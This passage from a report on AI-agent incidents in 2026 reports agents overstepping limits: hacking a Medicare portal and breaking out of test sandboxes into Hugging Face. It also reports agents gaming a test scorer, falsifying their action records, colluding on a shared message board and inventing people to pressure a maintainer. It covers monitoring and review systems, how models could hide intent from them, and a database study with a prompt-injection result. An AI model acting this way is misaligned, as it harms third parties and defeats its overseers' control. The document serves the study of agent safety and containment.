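OpenAI's agents also acted on systems that belonged to other people. From mid-May 2026, they filled DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, with their own posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

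OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

OpenAI was already under criticism because its agents had broken into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a poor reason not to tell the wiki's owners, who had to deal with thousands of unwanted posts, though it might be a fair reason to leave the incident out of a research report that needs only one example of each type. On 5 September, OpenAI said it would publish a framework for reporting such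 incidents.

Fortune later reported that, by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The number of published cases depends on how carefully OpenAI searches its records and what it chooses to disclose, so it doesn't show how often its agents misbehave.

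### The Australian Medicare portal

A more serious case occurred on 18 June, when one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When OpenAI promised the new framework, it had known about this case for 25 days but had not yet reported it to the Australian government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

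The agent was researching public spending on medical care. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files and wrote to files on the system, exceeding the access the portal gives outside researchers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found ways around blocks and would not accept "no" for an answer. OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

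The government learned of the breach 12 weeks after it happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing earlier evaluation work |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox meant for reports of security flaws |
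| 15 September | Australia's cyber security agency learns of the breach |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it in New York |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) gives the date the cyber agency found out. According to Mynavi News, the choice of mailbox caused a further delay because the message took time to reach the responsible ministers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays in Canberra, and the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion in June.

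The known damage was limited. The exposed data included health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Albanese said the incident might also have affected three other systems, run by the national health statistics institute, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. On 25 September the government set up a task force to investigate how extensive the breach was, why nobody had noticed it, and whether OpenAI could be criminally liable.

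Criminal liability may be hard to establish, because hacking laws commonly require intent and OpenAI says it didn't intend the agent's actions. But the 30 days of silence resulted from human decisions, and a rule requiring prompt notice would apply whatever caused the breach.

### Why agents go too far

OpenAI attributes most of the misbehavior in coding work to a mix of overeagerness to finish the task and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. Training may cause both if it rewards models mainly for completing tasks. These explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies.

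The system card has some evidence for excess persistence. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase, and saw stronger effects when the standing instructions told the model to keep going. A direct test would be to rerun the same sessions and change only the reasoning setting or that instruction. If severity 3 actions became much rarer, developers could reduce them by asking for less persistence, although the agent would probably also give up on some tasks it could have finished properly.

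Ambiguous instructions plausibly explain the copied credentials, since the user had asked the agent to keep the job running without saying how. They explain the virtual machine incident less well, because the user had named the three machines to delete. The Medicare agent had also met explicit blocks. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a clear prohibition to each session. If the agent still violated it, better wording would not be enough, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent deleted his database during a code freeze.

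Training may explain why agents exceed their instructions. Developers give a model many tasks and reward it when an automatic test finds that it succeeded. If the test checks only the result, the model earns the same reward for reaching it by a forbidden route. Models trained this way would be expected to exploit loopholes. The independent evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes in coding tests more than any public model METR had tested.

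The model cheated so often that METR could not measure its ability. As Transformer explains, METR estimates how long a human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The result was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success.

Impossible tasks may teach or provoke the same behavior. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that the companies, in their reports, blamed their agents' earlier break-ins partly on tasks that were too hard or impossible, which drove the models to "cheat", and partly on operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access.

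This evidence fits the training explanation but doesn't prove it. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one loses its reward when it takes an unauthorized action. If that copy also takes fewer unauthorized actions on unfamiliar tasks, the reward is probably an important cause. Only a developer with access to the training system can run this experiment at full scale.

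Some deletions can instead be explained as ordinary mistakes. An agent could confuse a temporary folder with a user's personal folder without intending to exceed its instructions.

Fewer visible cases wouldn't necessarily mean less misbehavior, either. METR (2026) found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught it, but a later model might simply hide it better. OpenAI's monitor judges misbehavior by the model's written reasoning. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that relying on that reasoning encourages models to hide their intentions and can miss harm the model wasn't aware of causing. Records of deleted files and refused logins would be better evidence because they don't depend on what the model wrote.

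For the two cases of weakened monitoring, OpenAI said that over-persistence was a possible cause but that it had no satisfying explanation.

### Reviewing actions before they run

The obvious remedy for what happened at Amazon is to require a second engineer's approval. Bonner recommends enforcing this across the organization, because Kiro's settings left the choice to individual engineers. A senior engineer who knows the system is more likely to recognize that deleting an environment will cause an outage. But senior engineers have limited time, and an agent can propose changes faster than they can read them.

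OpenAI has therefore handed much of the work to another model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex feature released in April. Codex can normally work freely inside its sandbox but has to ask the user before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies each of these requests instead, based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the action's likely effects. It gives a reason for each denial so that Codex can look for a safer method. Repeated denials end the session.

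The separation matters because the main agent is trying to finish the task, so it may treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run.

OpenAI illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from its own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
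| Denied, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Fewer interruptions also give people less reason to turn off approvals. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command starting with "python", which lets an agent run almost any code it writes.

The low denial rate doesn't show whether the reviewer catches dangerous actions, because probably few of the 720 requests were dangerous. In OpenAI's separate tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack, but only 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations that the user hadn't requested. If real cases resembled the artificial ones and every destructive action reached the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions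 would fall from 190 per million to about 18.

That is optimistic because the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still overwrite the project it is working on. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say it shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security. A model that deliberately hid its intentions could write a harmless-looking request. Auto-review also can't protect users in full access mode unless they turn it on, as the July deletions showed.

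### Narrower access, monitoring and training

Fixed access limits don't depend on another model's judgment. OpenAI requires Codex to run in a sandbox on its employees' machines. The agent can contact known internet addresses, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and is blocked from some others. Its web searches use pages that OpenAI has already stored. An agent limited to stored pages could not have probed the Medicare portal, but it also could not have looked up anything new there.

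OpenAI also checks agents' work afterwards. AINews reports that a system based on GPT-5.4 has examined tens of millions of records of internal coding agents and flags misbehavior within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported, plus others they had missed. These checks are useful for discovering patterns or revoking a misused credential, but they are far too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

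After the July reports, OpenAI said it would steer more users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. In the system card, OpenAI also advised users to supervise the agent, particularly over long sessions. Mowshowitz replied that users increasingly don't, because the purpose of such agents is to make supervision unnecessary.

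Training models not to overwrite users' work has so far given mixed results. OpenAI used to rely on cautious instructions to prevent this, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without those instructions. In a test that planted a user's changes in the agent's workspace, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving the changes alone. The two models were equal on a combined measure that also required finishing the task.

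## Hugging Face, July 2026: test agents break into production systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The incident falls into all three of this report's categories because the agents went far beyond their task, used other people's credentials and uploaded malicious files that Hugging Face's servers processed.

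The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking work and used versions that refused less often, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

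### An isolated test with a shared service

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a security flaw, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a secret string known as a flag. From 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

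The agents also used Artifactory to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. One agent left a message where others could find it, and this grew into a shared message board. Greenblatt and two researchers from METR investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

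Most of the agents in the test therefore took no part. But the board made a few successes available to hundreds of other agents, including some that OpenAI started days later. A password that one agent found stayed on the board after that agent's run ended.

### From a shared key to production credentials

OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same key to Artifactory so they could install packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, agents used this key in May to build an earlier message board, without exploiting a flaw. On 26 June, agents used the shared key to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the key from new research jobs in early July, but by then agents had already found several ways to misuse the service.

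On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The credentials allowed anyone who had them to upload data, and the agent posted them on the message board.

The agents then used uploaded datasets to obtain credentials from Hugging Face itself. To show the first rows of a dataset, a server on the site opens the uploaded file. Some file formats let a dataset refer to data in a separate file. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to files on that server. The server read its own settings, which included production credentials, and returned them as if they were rows of the dataset. Like Cline's bug-sorting agent, the server acted as a confused deputy.

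Later that day, a different malicious dataset made a server run an agent's commands. From there the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, messaging system and private network. Access to the private network let them bypass a barrier around the company's source code. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

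Narrow permissions stopped a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that took temporary credentials from a server and tried to use them to read other secrets. The agents that got further had found credentials with wider access, which a server that prepares dataset previews probably didn't need.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks them down by day:

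| Date in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up an outside base |
| 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

More than a quarter of these actions happened before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the total overstates what they did there. It also leaves out anything the company couldn't recover. Some reports say the attack lasted two and a half days and others four and a half, because they count from different starting points. The shorter figure fits the time inside Hugging Face, from early on Saturday 11 July to Monday afternoon.

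The harm to customers appears to have been small. According to the timeline in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. The company found no tampering with public models or published packages. But the agents copied some private data into public datasets on the site, sometimes without encrypting it, so other people could have seen it.

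Hugging Face was one of several outside parties affected. The agents took over an application that someone was running on Modal, a cloud service, and attacked from there. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used two of the accounts as a relay and a storage location, and only read data in the other two.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

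| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible training task attacks Artifactory to reach the internet, and fails |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
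| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents causes an Artifactory outage |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds the unauthorized administrator account, revokes credentials and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
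| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies realize they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The tool had detected a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections on a network. The staff who investigated traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines.

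OpenAI says the leaders who oversaw the response to the outage a week later, on 5 July, didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the known flaw in Artifactory and reported it to the developer, then let the tests resume. The agents still had very hard tasks and a service they could attack, and they were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July.

This account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behavior, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

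### Why Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI wasn't watching the agents closely enough to connect strange activity in its research systems with the damage at Hugging Face, which only had to notice that someone was misusing its servers.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a language model that sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly said that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the attack, but the company didn't know which model the agents used or who was running them. The attack had come through the application on Modal and through real users' accounts, which hid its origin. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and The Decoder says the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

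OpenAI monitored written reasoning for most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not for these tests. Its ordinary security tools monitored machines and accounts, so they could show that something was wrong in Artifactory, but not that an agent was planning to enter Hugging Face.

The 19 July alert concerned a separate attack, in which agents were taking control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them, and it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own records. Willison calls this exchange his favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

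Hugging Face didn't respond immediately, and the agents had more than two days in its production systems. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. It also closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what its clusters may run.

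When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyze the logs for its investigation, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Running a model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from going to another supplier. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

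*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's detailed timeline with the little OpenAI had published by late July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its full report a month later.

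### Cheating on a test

Both companies first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to ExploitGym. Hugging Face inferred this mainly from records of the agents' commands. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of motive, because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also conclude that the agents were cheating, but think the answers weren't their main goal.

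Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could fool it. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, with limited success.

The attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag. Many of the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

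Tasks that seemed impossible contributed a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also had large reasoning budgets, and those that worked longer were more likely to find the board.

OpenAI's review of earlier training supports the idea that training taught the model to behave this way. In one example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI had for its public models, but it doesn't settle the matter, because it isn't a controlled comparison and other things also changed during training.

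Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although many recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. Besides wanting to cheat, they tended to help agents they regarded as peers.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical." Another agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's servers until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent accepted as authorization. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent rather than a human attacker.

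### A failure of alignment or of security

People disagree about whether such incidents are failures of security or of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals or used methods their developers didn't want. The answer affects whether companies should put more effort into training or containment.

The case for calling this a security failure is strong. OpenAI told highly persistent models to attack software, turned off the usual safeguards and gave some of the models tasks that may have had no solution. It also connected them to a shared service with internet access, and its staff let the tests continue after a warning. With a better boundary or a quicker response, the same agents could have tried the same things without harming Hugging Face.

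But poor security doesn't explain why some agents attacked Hugging Face even though they knew it was out of bounds. Other agents refused to join in under similar conditions, so the test didn't force them to take part.

OpenAI accepts both explanations. In experiments after the incident, its models compromised outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers use. OpenAI also says that Auto-review, the feature that checks an agent's riskier actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a lot, though OpenAI calls some of the results preliminary. A hundredfold drop may still not be enough to prevent a similar attack. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents in this one, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found the credentials that let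 the others start.

Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control across the early internet and led to its author's conviction under that law. As in the Medicare case, prosecutors would struggle to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. It would be easier to investigate whether its staff were careless after the June alert.

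### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says these agents didn't have to break out, because a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left machines that should have been sealed off connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that everything around them was a simulation.

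In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its test environment to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude registered the missing name on PyPI and uploaded malware under it, as in slopsquatting. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to enter more of the company's systems. Claude had thought that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

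In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the application was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress, because the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three incidents in different tests.

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system it knew was real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

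Meta had a similar incident, in which one of its models gained internet access by mistake and exploited a flaw in an outside service. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same testing company, according to a Guardian report carried by Cybersecurity Docket.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on during a hacking exercise in late July. *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they don't give a reliable rate for either model.

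In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. It also left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used some of the accounts and files it had left behind. As at OpenAI, agents that testers ran separately found a way to help one another. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

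| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | About 700 agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Main effect | Break-in at Hugging Face | Break-ins at three organizations | Failed attempt to plant malicious code |

The OpenAI case is therefore the clearest evidence that agents can defeat a barrier, while the other cases are better evidence of what agents do without one. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Schneier says the institute's published prompts show that the agents went "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment". He was answering critics who argued that nobody should be surprised when models that are told to hack use the internet to do so. The institute admits that it hadn't told the agents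 to leave real people alone, but inventing people to deceive a stranger goes far beyond an exercise on a simulated network.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

All the testers whose agents reached the internet by mistake had relied on an internet block that nobody had checked well enough. Anthropic says it and Irregular should have tested every route to the internet before starting. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and promised stricter checks on outside testing companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says such tests usually have to be ready within 48 to 72 hours and often use different settings, which leaves little time for careful checks.

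Sealing a test off from the internet can make it less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, since a real attacker would have it. The AI Security Institute had also chosen to allow internet access, and says it failed to reconsider that choice as models improved. It will now require testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building controls that permit only particular connections. For example, an agent could get software tools from a copy prepared in advance, but it couldn't fetch anything the testers hadn't anticipated.

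The boundary also has to include every service the sandbox can reach. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and is putting two independent layers of network controls around risky tests, so that one flaw won't be enough for an agent to get out. Such tests can no longer reach the live internet, even indirectly, and may use only stored copies of web content. Giving each run its own short-lived key would help, because investigators could see which agent had used a key and cancel that key without stopping the other agents.

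Clearer instructions are easy to write and would probably have helped Anthropic, which thinks a prompt listing the permitted targets might have kept Claude off the internet. Testers can also avoid accidental targets by inventing company names that no real website uses. But instructions can't replace a barrier, because OpenAI's agents understood that Hugging Face was outside their task and broke in anyway.

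Testers can make agents less likely to cheat by ensuring that every task has a solution. The AI Security Institute found that mistakes in some of its prompts had made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means, and it now checks for this. Testers won't always be able to guarantee a solution for the hardest problems, where nobody knows whether one exists. OpenAI is therefore training its models with rewards for stopping or asking for clarification when a task seems broken.

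Tests have to be monitored while they run, and somebody has to be ready to stop them. The AI Security Institute's general security monitoring detected the institute's agent only because the agent used Tor, but staff then stopped every run within an hour. The institute is now adding monitoring designed for tests, which can block an action as it happens. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to tests and training runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

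OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitor, so a new kind of misbehavior might be harder to detect. An earlier alert also wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the staff who saw the 27 June alert let the test continue. The rule about pausing addresses that mistake more directly than the improved monitor does.

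These measures slow research down. By late August, OpenAI had paused some of its training to strengthen its systems, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also restricted access to the research model responsible for most of the attack. For tests by outside organizations, OpenAI plans to review how it agrees on the scope, when a test must stop and whom the testers must notify. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute said they would work with METR on independent reviews of their incidents.

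## Experiments on what limits the damage

A single incident can't show which safeguard would have mattered most. PocketOS might have kept its database with a more cautious model, a token with narrower permissions or a separate backup. Researchers can compare such safeguards by repeating a mistake many times and changing one condition. Of the protections they tested in 2026, backups worked best against data loss, because they work whatever caused the mistake. Permissions helped when they blocked the command that did the damage, and written instructions had mixed results.

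### A study of mistakes in databases

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues published a study of what happens when a mistaken command reaches a database. They filled each database with data for a fictional shop, in separate production and staging areas, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a trial as a permanent loss if it deleted or altered a protected record beyond what the task required and the database's own recovery features couldn't restore the record.

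The first part of the study used no AI. Scripts ran a fixed list of 22 mistakes, one of which turned out not to apply, on four databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Each mistake ran under several kinds of access:

- **Default access** is what the database offers straight after installation, which usually means an administrator account.
- **Least privilege** is a restricted account that can read, add, change and delete records but can't delete whole tables.
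- **A blocklist** is a filter in front of the database that rejects commands matching dangerous patterns.

The scripts also combined least privilege with the blocklist, and ran everything both with and without the minimum backup that the database's makers document.

In the second part, six small language models worked as agents on nine databases in 9,468 trials. They received ordinary requests that contained a trap. One request was to clean up staging before the testers started work the next day. Another said the disk was 95% full and asked the agent to free some space. The agents had either default access or least privilege. Nobody had prepared a backup, so the study's evidence on backups comes from the scripts.

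### One mistake under each protection

One of the scripted mistakes is a cleanup meant for staging that runs on production instead. It deletes rows with ordinary commands, which a restricted account needs for its daily work. The table compares it with a command that deletes the whole orders table. The results were the same on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. (SQLite has no user accounts to restrict.)

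| Protection | Staging cleanup runs on production | Command deletes the orders table |
|---|---|---|
| Default access, no backup | Rows lost | Table lost |
| Least privilege | Rows lost | Database refuses |
| Blocklist | Rows lost | Filter rejects the command |
| Least privilege and blocklist | Rows lost | Stopped |
| Backup | Rows restored | Table restored |

Neither the account nor the filter blocked the misdirected cleanup, because the same commands would have been correct in staging. An account limited to staging would have stopped it, but the study's restricted account covered both areas.

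Across the four databases, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected records under default access without a backup, and none did with a backup. Kaya and colleagues got the same result whether they tried the recovery immediately or after ten minutes.

This shows that the documented backup methods work, but not how much data a real business would lose, because the scripts made each backup just after loading the data and nobody changed anything before the mistake. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the setup also keeps a log of changes, so an administrator can restore the backup and replay the log up to the moment before the mistake. The SQLite backup was a plain copy of the file, so restoring it would lose everything added since.

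Restoring data doesn't undo all the damage. One scripted mistake created a new administrator account, which survived the restoration on MySQL and MariaDB because the backup covered only the shop's data. Restoring data also can't take back a customer list that an agent has already sent to someone.

Least privilege and the blocklist stopped different mistakes:

| Type of mistake | Cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the blocklist |
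|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting tables or databases | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguising a command to get past the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The blocklist's perfect score on changing many rows is weak evidence, because Kaya and colleagues wrote its rules and the list of mistakes in the same week. The scores for least privilege follow from its definition, since an account without permission to alter tables can't alter them. Administrators can still use these scores to see which mistakes such an account allows.

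### What the agents destroyed

The agents' results varied more between databases. The table shows the share of trials with a permanent loss for the four main models, with about 432 trials in each cell. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table.

| Database | Any loss, default access | Any loss, least privilege | Original records, default access | Original records, least privilege |
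|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | n/a | 6.2% | n/a |

Agents destroyed protected records in 62 of the 432 trials on Cassandra, about as often as on PostgreSQL, but no records were permanently lost. Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, and those snapshots restored all the records. This is the best evidence that recovery can matter more than the agent's behavior. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default. The researchers tested recovery within seconds, so a company that noticed the deletion after ten minutes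 would do worse than these results suggest.

More than half of the losses under default access (215 of 392) affected only the spare copy of the orders table. One task told the agent to remove everything the application didn't use, and its list of what the application used left out the copy, so deleting the copy followed the instruction literally. The loss could still be serious if the company relied on the copy as its backup.

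Least privilege protected the original records on Valkey and Kafka by blocking commands that would otherwise have destroyed them. On Valkey, production data was in the area that every connection opens first. Many agents trying to empty staging didn't switch areas first and emptied production instead. The restricted account couldn't empty any area.

On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, least privilege barely changed the loss of original records, because the account could still delete or alter them. In the task about disk space, the database blocked agents from emptying or deleting a table, and they then deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Other losses came from prompt injection. A support note contained an instruction for AI assistants to delete every canceled order, and agents that read it on PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite or ClickHouse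 obeyed 35 to 48% of the time.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. Under default access, the four main models caused permanent losses in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. Larger models did no better within the range tested, though the researchers ran each task only once for this comparison.

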